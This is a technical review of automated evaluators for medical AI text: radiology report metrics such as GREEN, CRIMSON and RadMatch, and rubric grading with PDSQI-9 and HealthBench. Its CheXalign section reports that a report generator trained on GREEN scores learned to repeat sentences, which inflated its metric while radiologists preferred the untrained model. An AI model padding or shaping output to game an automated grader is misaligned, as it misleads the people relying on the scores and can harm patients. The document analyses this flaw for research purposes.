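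Omissions may be harder to count because the judge has to notice something that isn't in the text. But both prompts contain GREEN's note about evaluating only findings that appear in both reports, which may have caused the same weakness in the GREEN paper's results. Deleting the note and rerunning the test would take little effort, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Undercounting matters most for the worst reports, because a generator that omits three findings per report can look only slightly worse than a generator that omits one.

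### RadMatch: extract, match, grade

In GREEN and CRIMSON, the judge does the whole evaluation in one pass. *RadMatch* divides it into three steps and stores the result of each, so a radiologist can look up why a report lost points.

In the first step, the judge separately breaks each report into single findings, including normal ones, and labels each finding critical, urgent, notable or routine. In the second step, it matches findings about the same thing. "Moderate bilateral pleural effusions" in the reference can match two findings in the candidate, one for each side. "Pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" also match, so the contradiction counts as one error instead of two, an omission and an invented finding.

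In the third step, fixed rules and the judge compare the details of each match, such as side, size, severity and change since the last scan. The main score is the number of errors on findings labeled critical, urgent or notable, so lower is better.

Software checks that every finding appears in the output of the matching step, either in a match or on the list of unmatched findings. If one is missing, the judge has to repeat the step. This check detects missing findings but not bad medical judgment.

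CRIMSON ignores all normal findings, but RadMatch can penalize a report for omitting one. For example, if a doctor orders a CT scan because of a suspected blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report. RadMatch labels it critical and counts its omission as a significant error.

However, RadMatch's error count doesn't reflect all the differences between its four urgency labels. In the earlier example, missing the tension pneumothorax counts as one significant error, and missing the cervical rib counts as none if the judge labels it routine. But missing a 7 mm gallbladder polyp, which is labeled notable because it needs follow-up, counts the same as missing the pneumothorax.

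Processing one pair of reports at a time on two consumer graphics cards, RadMatch takes 7 to 13 seconds per pair for chest X-rays and about 50 seconds for body CT. Its scores can also vary between runs. Huang and colleagues ran it five times on 50 pairs with a different open model as the judge. With that model's default randomness, only 10% of the pairs got the same score every time. With the randomness turned off, 82% did. GREEN's scores were the same in every run.

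### RadMatch's agreement with radiologists

Most existing datasets with error counts by radiologists were for chest X-rays, so *RadMatch* introduced MetricEval-BodyCT for CT. It starts from 100 real reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times and inserted up to seven errors per version. Two of four radiologists then read each of the 300 versions without knowing which errors the model had planned.

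The two radiologists logged 1,582 errors but called only 29% of them significant, although every inserted error was meant to be significant. They agreed much more closely on the number of errors (tau of 0.69) than on the number of significant errors (tau of 0.40).

The table shows results for RadMatch with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The "one question" column shows results from a simpler test, in which the same model was given both reports and asked how many clinically significant errors there were.

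| Compared with the experts' error counts | RadMatch | One question | CRIMSON | GREEN score | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.18 | not reported |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| RadPref, all errors | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
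| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

RadMatch beats CRIMSON and the GREEN score in every row. On significant errors in CT reports, it agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, but only because the experts agreed so little. When all errors in the same reports are counted, its agreement with experts is well below the agreement between them.

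The comparison with GREEN also overstates RadMatch's advantage, because it sets RadMatch's error count against GREEN's ratio. GREEN's error count reached 0.79 on ReXVal, the same as RadMatch. On RadEvalExpert, the VERT study got 0.51 to 0.56 from GREEN's error count with newer judge models. That study used only part of the dataset, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of RadMatch's lead comes from counting errors instead of dividing by matches.

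Huang and colleagues, who were testing a cheaper evaluator of their own, provide some outside support for RadMatch. In both of their datasets, RadMatch agreed with the experts on significant errors better than their evaluator did. On RadEvalX, a set of 100 generated chest X-ray reports, RadMatch had a tau of 0.49 for significant errors, while GREEN and their evaluator both had 0.35.

### The radiologists' audit

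Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 reports, most of them CT. Each radiologist reviewed 20 reports and confirmed or corrected every match, error and grade, 1,091 items in total.

The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted were errors of some kind. RadMatch was less accurate at judging significance. Of the 100 errors it called significant, the radiologists kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4 as not being errors. They also found 13 significant errors that RadMatch had either called insignificant or missed.

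These rates are probably somewhat high. The radiologists saw RadMatch's answer before they gave their own, and it's easier to accept a plausible answer than to find a different one. Only one radiologist reviewed each report, so part of the disagreement about significance could be ordinary variation between radiologists. Still, few evaluators have had their separate decisions checked, and an overall correlation would not have shown that the problem lies in significance rather than in matching.

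### Why the rankings reverse

The table collects the comparisons between CRIMSON and GREEN's score.

| Test | Who built it | What the experts recorded | CRIMSON | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadJudge | CRIMSON's developers | Correct order of reports | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| RadPref | CRIMSON's developers | Number of errors | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| RadEvalExpert, same judge model for both | A team that included two of GREEN's developers | Number of errors | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
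| RadEvalExpert, each with its own model | The same team | Number of significant errors | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| RaTE-Eval | Another group | Overall score | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | RadMatch's developers | Number of significant errors | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| ReEvalMed | Another group | Whether a change matters | 77.8% | 47.5% |

Evaluators tend to do best on tests built by their own developers. CRIMSON's best result is on RadJudge, and RadMatch has the highest agreement on MetricEval-BodyCT among the published evaluators. This can happen without cheating, because a team that believes urgency matters will write an evaluator that weighs urgency and a test that rewards it. New evaluators also usually beat GREEN in the papers that introduce them. *ReFINE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tau of 0.75 for its own evaluator and 0.64 for GREEN. The GREEN figure matches GREEN's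 score on ReXVal, where GREEN's plain error count would have beaten both figures.

The VERT study is more neutral on this point, because its team built neither dataset and had no stake in whether GREEN or CRIMSON came second. But neutral tests also give conflicting results. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, tested whether evaluators could tell serious errors from harmless changes, using 400 pairs of reports from ReEvalMed, half with each. CRIMSON was right 77.8% of the time on average and GREEN 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

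Differences in what the experts recorded explain much of this. ReEvalMed focuses on whether a single difference matters, which is what CRIMSON's weights are for. GREEN's judge rarely labels an error insignificant, so a harmless change can lower its score as much as a dangerous one. In RadPref, the metrics' ranking also depends on what the experts recorded, even within one set of reports. Against the radiologists' ratings, CRIMSON and RadMatch tied at 0.64. Against the same radiologists' count of all errors, RadMatch reached 0.78, GREEN 0.62 and CRIMSON 0.54.

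The two RadEvalExpert rows show that an evaluator needs to be identified by both its name and the model it runs on. GREEN came out behind CRIMSON when it used its own small model from 2024, but ahead when its prompt and CRIMSON were run on the same newer models. The two comparisons also used different parts of the dataset.

Report length also affects these results, since longer reports can contain more errors. *RadMatch* tested the candidate report's word count as if it were an evaluator. On ReXVal, word count had a tau of 0.59 with the experts' error counts, close to the GREEN score. On RadEvalExpert, its tau was 0.24, slightly higher than that of either GREEN or CRIMSON. When *RadMatch* compared only candidates for the same scan, its lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

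RadPref avoids this by pairing candidates for the same scan, but it has another weakness. *CRIMSON* describes several methods for producing candidates, including choosing reports at random, but according to *RadMatch*, every pair in the released data compares a MedGemma report with a GPT report. If one kind is usually better, an evaluator can do well by telling the two kinds apart, without judging the individual findings correctly. Such a difference in quality seems likely if the GPT reports are edited copies of the reference, which some of the methods in *CRIMSON* would produce. RadPref is therefore weak evidence of how well CRIMSON would choose between two drafts from the same generator, which was the task in GREEN's preference test.

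### Whether more detail brings better agreement

A more detailed rubric doesn't always make a judge agree better with experts, although CRIMSON and RadMatch are built on the idea that it does. The clearest evidence comes from RadMatch, which reports that the same model, when asked a single question, agreed with radiologists about as well on most of the targets as when it followed RadMatch's three steps, and better on all errors in CT reports.

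Huang and colleagues found much the same with an evaluator built on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. One version used a single question per finding, whether the other report supports it. A longer version used seven, including questions about negation and clinical significance. Their taus were 0.57 and 0.58 on RadEvalX, and both were 0.40 on RadEvalExpert.

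Lu and colleagues had the judge work in two steps, first listing the differences between the reports and then deciding which of them mattered. This raised GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 70.5% to 82.3% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 87.8% to 74.5%. Claude's single-pass accuracy was also higher than CRIMSON's 77.8%.

Detailed error labels do help when they capture a distinction that the experts also made. On ReXVal, weighting CRIMSON's error count by urgency raised its tau with the radiologists' significant errors from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. Leaving out routine errors raised RadMatch's agreement on significant errors in CT reports from 0.38 to 0.45. It also lowered RadMatch's agreement on all errors from 0.53 to 0.40, so the labels are useful only if the experts recorded significance.

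Despite its high correlations, the single question also overcounted significant errors. On the CT reports, it found an average of 2.4 per report, while the radiologists found 0.8 and RadMatch found 1.2. Its counts followed the insignificant errors the radiologists found as closely as the significant ones, so it was counting errors of every kind. RadMatch's counts followed the significant errors much more closely. The single question can therefore be used to rank reports by how much is wrong with them, but not to measure how many dangerous errors a generator makes.

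The longer procedure also shows what kinds of mistakes a generator makes. *RadMatch* compared 13 CT report generators with a fixed text that describes every patient as normal. Of 41 combinations of generator and dataset, 38 had more significant errors than the fixed text, because the generators invented more findings than they correctly reported. One generator, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the abdominal scans whose reference report described a prostate.

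## CheXalign: GREEN used as a training signal

An evaluator that scores reports can also help train the model that writes them. The model writes several reports for one X-ray, the evaluator ranks them, and further training makes the model more likely to write reports like the top-ranked one. Radiologists don't have to read anything new. But if the evaluator mistakenly ranks a bad report first, the model learns to write more reports like it.

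Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GREEN as a training signal in *Preference Fine-Tuning for Factuality in Chest X-Ray Interpretation Models Without Human Feedback*. Every model they trained scored higher on GREEN than the original model. The two highest-scoring models wrote much longer reports, mostly by repeating themselves, and radiologists preferred the original model's report to theirs about four times out of five.

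### How GREEN produced the training data

The team, which included Ostmeier and other developers of GREEN, started with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model by Chen and colleagues. They took 80,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR, had CheXagent write four reports for each, and scored the reports with GREEN. The highest-scoring report became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. The team dropped 1,246 examples because all four reports had the same score.

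The chosen reports had an average GREEN score of 0.63, and the rejected ones 0.26. With a gap this large, GREEN probably picked the better report more often than in its preference test, where it matched the radiologists' preferences on 62% of pairs. But choosing the highest-scoring report out of four also favors reports that GREEN has overrated.

The chosen reports were about 7% longer, at 56 words compared with 53. The extra words may describe more of the X-ray rather than just pad the report.

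### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. It makes the model more likely to write the better output and less likely to write the worse one, relative to the model before training. *RRG-DPO*, a paper on another radiology system, explains that DPO does this in one stage, while older methods first train a separate model to predict rewards.

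For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × (log *r*(chosen) − log *r*(rejected)))

Here *r* is the probability that the new model writes the report, divided by the probability that the original model does. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the new model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen report and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

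GREEN's scores don't appear in the formula, so a pair scored 0.50 and 0.45 has the same influence as a pair scored 1 and 0. The formula also doesn't control length.

Hein and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods:

- IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios instead of an ever larger one
- KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each report, not pairs
- SimPO uses the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so that length matters less
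- ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected report to ordinary training on the chosen one

### Scores, lengths and radiologists' choices

The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR test cases. The error column adds up GREEN's counts for its six types of significant error, and the last column shows how often radiologists preferred the trained model's report to the original CheXagent's.

| Model | GREEN score | Average length in words | Significant errors per report, counted by GREEN | Preferred by radiologists |
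|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CheXagent | 0.249 | 63 | 4.91 | |
| DPO | 0.354 | 158 | 4.19 | 17% |
| IPO | 0.349 | 113 | 4.22 | 23% |
| KTO | 0.340 | 78 | 4.26 | 55% |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 69 | 4.33 | 62% |
| SimPO | 0.315 | 64 | 4.30 | 48% |

DPO raised the GREEN score by 42%. On CheXpert Plus, a dataset from another hospital that wasn't part of this training, it raised the score by 57%. None of the methods significantly harmed CheXagent's performance on six other tasks, such as identifying diseases and answering questions about an X-ray.

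DPO also made the reports 2.5 times as long on MIMIC-CXR and 3.15 times as long on CheXpert Plus. Hein and colleagues found that the extra length came from repeated words and sentences, sometimes slightly reworded. The DPO reports fell into a shorter and a longer group, and almost every report in the longer group repeated whole sentences. *RadMatch* correctly mentions the repetition when it cites this work, but it describes the reports as "up to" 2.5 times longer, which leaves out the higher CheXpert Plus figure.

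For the reader study, four board-certified radiologists compared reports on 60 X-rays for each of five training methods, making 300 comparisons. The published standard errors fit 60 judgments per method, so only one radiologist seems to have judged each comparison, and the study can't show how often two would have agreed. The results for DPO and IPO are much too low to be chance. ORPO's 62% is less certain, because a model no better than the original would do at least this well about one time in 20. When radiologists preferred an ORPO report, the most common reason was that it contained less false information.

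GREEN ranked the five methods in almost the opposite order from the radiologists. The two rankings match on only two of the ten pairs of methods, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Five methods are very few for a correlation, and the radiologists' results for KTO, ORPO and SimPO are close together. But the two methods with the highest GREEN scores were clearly the two that radiologists liked least.

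GREEN's error count agreed with radiologists better than the GREEN score did on ReXVal, but it did not help here. It ranked DPO first and ORPO last among the trained models. Repetition isn't one of GREEN's six error types, so a report can repeat itself without adding to the error count.

Judging by the separate error counts, DPO's extra text seems to have contributed little. Its reports were 2.5 times as long as the original model's but missed an average of 2.43 findings, compared with 2.40. KTO reduced the average to 2.07 with only 23% more text. DPO did reduce invented findings from 1.82 to 1.16 per report, so its reports may have been more accurate in that respect, but the radiologists still didn't want them.

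DPO lowered two older metrics, ROUGE-L (from 0.274 to 0.237) and BERTScore, which was a warning sign. Only KTO and ORPO improved all six metrics in the study on both datasets, and they were the only methods that radiologists preferred to the original more than half the time. ROUGE-L measures medical accuracy poorly, but it was useful here because the training hadn't optimized for it.

### Why repetition pays

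Under GREEN's formula, a report with four matched findings and two significant errors scores 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the report repeats its correct statements and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 8/(8 + 2), or 0.80, although the report contains no new information.

| | Counted matches | Counted errors | GREEN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Correct statements repeated | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
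| Everything repeated and counted again | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |

Repetition therefore raises the GREEN score only if the matches grow faster than the errors. Normal findings are good ones to repeat, because most of them are correct on most X-rays. In one example, a model trained with DPO reported no pneumothorax and no pleural effusion, then repeated both at the end of the report in slightly different words.

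When *RadMatch* repeated whole reports, including their errors, the average GREEN score still rose, so GREEN's judge must count repeated matches more readily than repeated errors. GREEN does penalize extra claims that the reference doesn't support. Adding five generic normal statements lowered the average score by 0.06, and adding three hedged statements about abnormalities lowered it by 0.32.

The formula explains why repetitive reports score well, but not how the model learned to write them. It didn't learn to do this by trial and error, because GREEN scored only the original model's reports and the trained model got no further feedback. Hein and colleagues suspect that DPO exaggerated the small difference in length between the chosen and rejected reports, as an earlier study had found it does in general chat.

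CheXalign's choice of training settings may have made the repetition worse. The paper tuned the settings specific to each method by GREEN score alone, so it would have kept a setting that raised the score even if that setting also produced more repetition.

### Why validation didn't reveal the problem

GREEN's good agreement with experts on ReXVal doesn't show that it can handle repetitive reports, because the candidates in ReXVal are real radiologists' reports, and radiologists rarely write the same sentence several times. Training with an evaluator's scores can produce kinds of text that the validation set doesn't contain, and it is most likely to produce the kinds that the evaluator overrates.

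Adding repetitive reports to the validation set doesn't necessarily expose the problem either. When *RadMatch* duplicated every candidate in ReXVal, GREEN's tau with the radiologists' error counts was 0.63, compared with 0.62 without the duplication. Most scores went up, but the reports' ranking stayed much the same. To reveal the problem, a test has to compare padded reports with unpadded ones, as the reader study did.

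### Controlling length

Hein and colleagues recommended explicit control of report length, which one of their five methods, SimPO, already had. SimPO raised the GREEN score by 26% on MIMIC-CXR, where its reports were as long as the original model's, and by 18% on CheXpert Plus, where they were slightly shorter. But radiologists preferred SimPO's reports to the original model's only 48% of the time.

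The published version of the study, *CheXalign* (2025), adds length-controlled DPO, which penalizes length during training, and a length-adjusted GREEN score. It also reports CheXbert scores, which measure how well a report identifies 14 categories of findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. The table shows the main results for models trained on preferences based on GREEN scores.

| Model | GREEN, CheXpert Plus | Length-adjusted GREEN, CheXpert Plus | CheXbert average, MIMIC-CXR |
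|---|---|---|---|
| Original CheXagent | 0.248 | 0.202 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.322 | 0.222 | 51.4 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 0.330 | 0.268 | 48.1 |
| KTO | 0.341 | 0.266 | 51.7 |

(DPO's GREEN score is lower than the 0.391 it reached on CheXpert Plus in the first version, probably because the team used different training settings.)

Controlling for length in DPO worked, as measured by GREEN itself. Ordinary DPO improved the GREEN score by 30%, but by only 10% after adjusting for length. Length-controlled DPO improved both the unadjusted and adjusted scores by about a third.

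On CheXbert, ordinary DPO raised the average by 3.5 points, but length-controlled DPO raised it by only 0.2, well within the margin of error. The length penalty seems to have removed most of the medical improvement along with the padding. KTO kept both gains without an explicit length penalty, so it looks like the better choice. However, radiologists compared only the models from the first version, so nobody knows whether they would prefer the reports from length-controlled DPO.

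### Training on other metrics

Hein and colleagues at first decided against using BERTScore to choose training pairs, because two sentences can look alike and have opposite medical meanings, but they did test it in *CheXalign*. On CheXagent, all five methods they tested gave better CheXbert scores with pairs chosen using BERTScore (53.0 to 54.6) than with pairs chosen using GREEN (48.1 to 51.7). On a newer model, CheXagent-2, the pairs chosen using GREEN gave slightly better results, at 56.4 compared with 55.0.

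A board-certified radiologist also checked reports on three X-rays. The models trained with GREEN made no clear errors, while those trained with BERTScore made some. Three X-rays are too few to show which metric is the better training signal. Still, the CheXbert results suggest that the evaluator that agrees best with experts may not produce the best model.

Other metrics fail in ways that a limit on length would not prevent. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on RadGraph F1, the metric based on medical terms, produced very short reports and improved no other metric. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes how strings of common medical keywords earn a high RadGraph score even when the text makes no sense.

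Even for repetition, a length limit helps only if it is strict enough. *DobicVLM* (2026), which doesn't train on GREEN, gives full credit for any length between 80 and 450, and length makes up only 5% of its total reward. DPO's average report of 158 words would have received full credit under that rule, but it would have exceeded a limit based on the reference reports, which averaged 66 words on MIMIC-CXR.

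## PDSQI-9 and HealthBench: rubric grading of clinical summaries and health conversations

GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch compare a generated report with a radiologist's report on the same scan. Most other medical text has no such reference. Two doctors can write very different summaries of one patient's record, and both can be good. A rubric can replace the reference by listing what a good text should contain and avoid.

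PDSQI-9 is a rubric for grading summaries of patient records on the same nine attributes each time. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models answer health questions. Physicians wrote its criteria, many of which apply to only one conversation. In published results on both rubrics, language model judges perform nearly as well as physicians or slightly better. As in Essen, some of these comparisons favor the judge because they measure it against the consensus of several physicians.

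### Nine attributes for every summary

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presented PDSQI-9, a version of an older rubric for doctors' own notes that is meant for generated summaries. The older rubric didn't cover mistakes typical of language models, such as invented facts.

Eight of the PDSQI-9's nine attributes use a five-point scale: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized. The ninth, "stigmatizing", is a yes-or-no question about the summary's language. Invented facts lower the score for "accurate", and omissions lower it for "thorough". "Synthesized" measures whether the summary connects the facts into an overall picture for the doctor reading it.

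*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could apply the rubric in place of physicians. It used 200 summaries from the original PDSQI-9 study, written by GPT-4o and two smaller models. Each summary covered three to five of a patient's earlier visits, for a doctor about to see that patient. Seven physicians had rated the summaries, though not every physician rated every summary.

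Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries to develop and train judges and kept 40 for testing. The judge received the original notes, the summary, the rubric and the doctor's specialty, just as the physicians had. For each attribute, the researchers compared the physicians' median score with the judge's median over seven runs.

The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, with five examples in its prompt. Its intraclass correlation with the physicians was 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854), which required seven runs per summary. One run took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, or about 35 cents for all seven, compared with 10 minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician.

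### What the 0.818 measures

The physicians' own intraclass correlation was 0.867, so the judge seems to come close to human-human agreement. But the two figures aren't comparable. Croxford and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that estimates how reliable the average of several raters is, and an average is more reliable than any one rater. If single raters have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* raters has

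*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The 0.818 is for two "raters", the physicians' median and the judge's median, and corresponds to an *r* of 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure in the same paper, is similar, at 0.68. If the physicians' 0.867 covers all seven of them, it corresponds to an *r* of only 0.48. Medians of seven scores are much less noisy than one person's scores, so the judge's higher *r* doesn't show that it is better than a physician. A fair test would leave out each physician in turn and compare both that physician and the judge with the median of the other six.

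The figure also seems to combine all the attributes, since the width of its interval fits a little over 300 ratings, or about eight for each of the 40 summaries. Combining attributes can make agreement look better than it is. If the physicians and the judge all gave nearly every summary a 5 for "comprehensible" and a 2 for "cited", the correlation would be high even if the judge couldn't tell a good summary from a bad one.

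The intraclass correlation of 0.818 also doesn't reflect the judge's leniency, because the consistency version used here ignores systematic differences between raters. The median difference from the physicians' scores was zero, but most of the judge's scores were equal to theirs or one point higher. The Essen judges also overrated some PDSQI-style criteria, including "accurate".

Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician at a time with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is weak evidence that the judge is as good as a physician, because six physicians remained on the panel each time.

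### Prompts, training and panels

The table shows how the intraclass correlation changed with examples and training.

| Judge | No examples | With examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.560 |

Examples made the smallest judge's scores much worse, but the changes for the other three judges were small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-4o, five examples lowered the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha but raised Gwet's AC2 from 0.77 to 0.81. Genovese and colleagues cite this study as evidence that examples made GPT-4o worse, which is true of the first two measures but not of AC2.

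The judge was first trained to reproduce the physicians' scores, then went through direct preference optimization, which CheXalign used on report generators. The preferred output was the physicians' median scores, and the rejected output was the same scores raised by one point, to discourage leniency. Llama improved a great deal. Mixtral gained only 0.013, although a single run took 24 hours for the first stage and 60 for the second.

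A panel of judges didn't help either. In the best panel, one copy of o3-mini acted as a high scorer, another acted as a low scorer, and a third made the final decision. The panel's intraclass correlation was 0.768, compared with 0.803 for o3-mini alone without examples. In one case, the physicians' median score for "organized" was 3, and o3-mini alone also gave a 3 because one event was out of order. Both scorers on the panel gave a 5, even the one meant to be strict, and the third copy accepted that score. But the panel's errors were more evenly split between too high and too low, so it might estimate an average score better than the single judge.

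Reasoning models did better than GPT-4o, especially on "cited", "organized" and "synthesized". GPT-4o gave one summary a 5 for "synthesized" because the summary grouped the medical themes. The physicians' median was 2, and o3-mini also gave a 2, on the grounds that the summary listed loosely grouped statements without identifying the urgent problems.

The study found no sign that GPT-4o favored its own summaries, which it scored lower than Mixtral did on 55% of attributes. This check was limited because Mixtral was generally more lenient, so GPT-4o could have given the lower scores even if it favored its own writing. The larger study by Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by using rankings, and it did find self-preference.

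### How HealthBench computes a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should contain, and negative points penalize something harmful or wrong. A grader, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The score for one conversation is

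points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, missed last night's dose and asks whether to take two tonight. The penalty in this example is a real HealthBench criterion, quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The other four criteria are made up.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
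| Tells the patient not to take a double dose | 8 | met | not met |
| Advises calling the clinic or a pharmacist | 5 | not met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 3 | met | met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | not met | met |
| Score | | 11 / 20 = 0.55 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 |

Answer B meets more of the positive criteria but gives dangerous advice, so it scores lower. If the grader overlooked the dangerous advice, B would score 12/20, or 0.60, and beat A, even though the grader would still have been right on nine of its ten decisions. Accuracy and macro F1 count every decision equally, so they can't show whether a grader's mistakes fall on criteria worth 3 points or 10.

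Some rubrics count the same mistake twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation about a patient with hemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. One criterion gives 10 points for telling the user at the start of the answer to call for help, and another deducts 10 for failing to say so. The other two criteria are worth 7 and 8 points. The answer met only the one worth 7, so it scored (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12. One sentence at the start telling the user to call for help would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. An omission this serious should probably lower the score a lot, but the size of the drop shouldn't depend on how many criteria overlap.

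Teams also handle negative scores differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Ravichandran and colleagues' code sets each negative score to 0 before averaging. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) follows the original HealthBench paper, which keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. A model that scored −0.12 on one conversation and 0.68 on another would average 0.34 by the first method and 0.28 by the second. The difference matters most on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations on which models often score near zero.

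### HealthBench's grader and physicians

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other when judging whether answers met the criteria. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples that physicians had already graded, and found a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

Neither figure is high. Guessing at random, while marking criteria as met as often as the physicians did, would give a macro F1 of 0.5. So two physicians reading the same answer often disagree about whether it meets a given criterion.

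Agnoli and colleagues used the grader to score Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but the separate penalties were more informative than this average. When the rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, GPT-4.1 judged that 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Given this level of agreement, physicians would need to check a sample of those verdicts before anyone relied on the exact percentage.

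HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, and others that apply to only one conversation. A grader that does well on the consensus criteria might do worse on the conversation-specific ones, which can depend on details such as the dose of a particular drug. The Japanese version of HealthBench directly tests such conversation-specific criteria.

### Replication in Japan

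Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care, with 1,022 criteria. Two physicians independently graded one model's answer in each of 77 conversations. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both graded, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements.

All nine graders in the study agreed with this final version more closely than the two physicians had agreed with each other. The best, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, had a macro F1 of 0.851 and a kappa of 0.70. GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest macro F1, 0.795. Hisada and colleagues write that earlier studies fit this pattern, including MedHELM (2026), a broad test of language models on medical tasks.

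But the graders had an easier target. They were compared with final labels in which the group had corrected many mistakes, while the two physicians were compared with each other, and both had made mistakes. If each physician is right 86% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 76% of criteria, which matches the study. Each would also agree with a perfect answer key 86% of the time, about the same as the best grader. By this estimate, Qwen is about as good as one physician, not clearly better.

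The best grader's scores for individual conversations differed from the final scores by 0.144 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two physicians who applied the same rubric to the same answer gave scores that differed by 0.235, a large gap on that scale.

Reasoning before the verdict didn't help here. Qwen's macro F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.825 or 0.820 when it reasoned first, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score barely changed. Croxford and colleagues found that reasoning did help with summaries, but they compared different models, so reasoning wasn't the only difference.

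### Mistakes in the rubric

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still produce a bad score if the criteria are wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries. One rubric deducted 8 points for first-aid advice that was desirable. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

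Other criteria were correct only for certain countries. In a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the translated rubric required the answer to give Brazil's emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers to the Japanese user did so. After the physicians changed the numbers to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met the criterion. The score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer rose from 0.51 to 0.84 with the corrected rubric.

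These errors had little effect on the ranking of models, since the translated and adapted versions ranked 18 models similarly (Kendall's tau of 0.82). But when the text of a criterion had changed, the grader's verdicts on identical answers differed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when it saw an unchanged criterion again. A developer who only wants to know which model is best might not notice the faulty criteria, but they matter to anyone who uses individual verdicts to find dangerous answers or to train a model.

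### Replication in China

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Unlike HealthBench, it gives all criteria equal weight and has no penalties. Two groups of physicians, 135 in total, separately graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases. Each group made 82,500 decisions.

The macro F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. The groups often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to the emergency room. One physician may accept a strong hint that another considers insufficient. Rewriting the criterion to specify whether the answer must state the point explicitly might resolve many of these disagreements.

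| Grader | Macro F1 with the physicians |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.826 |

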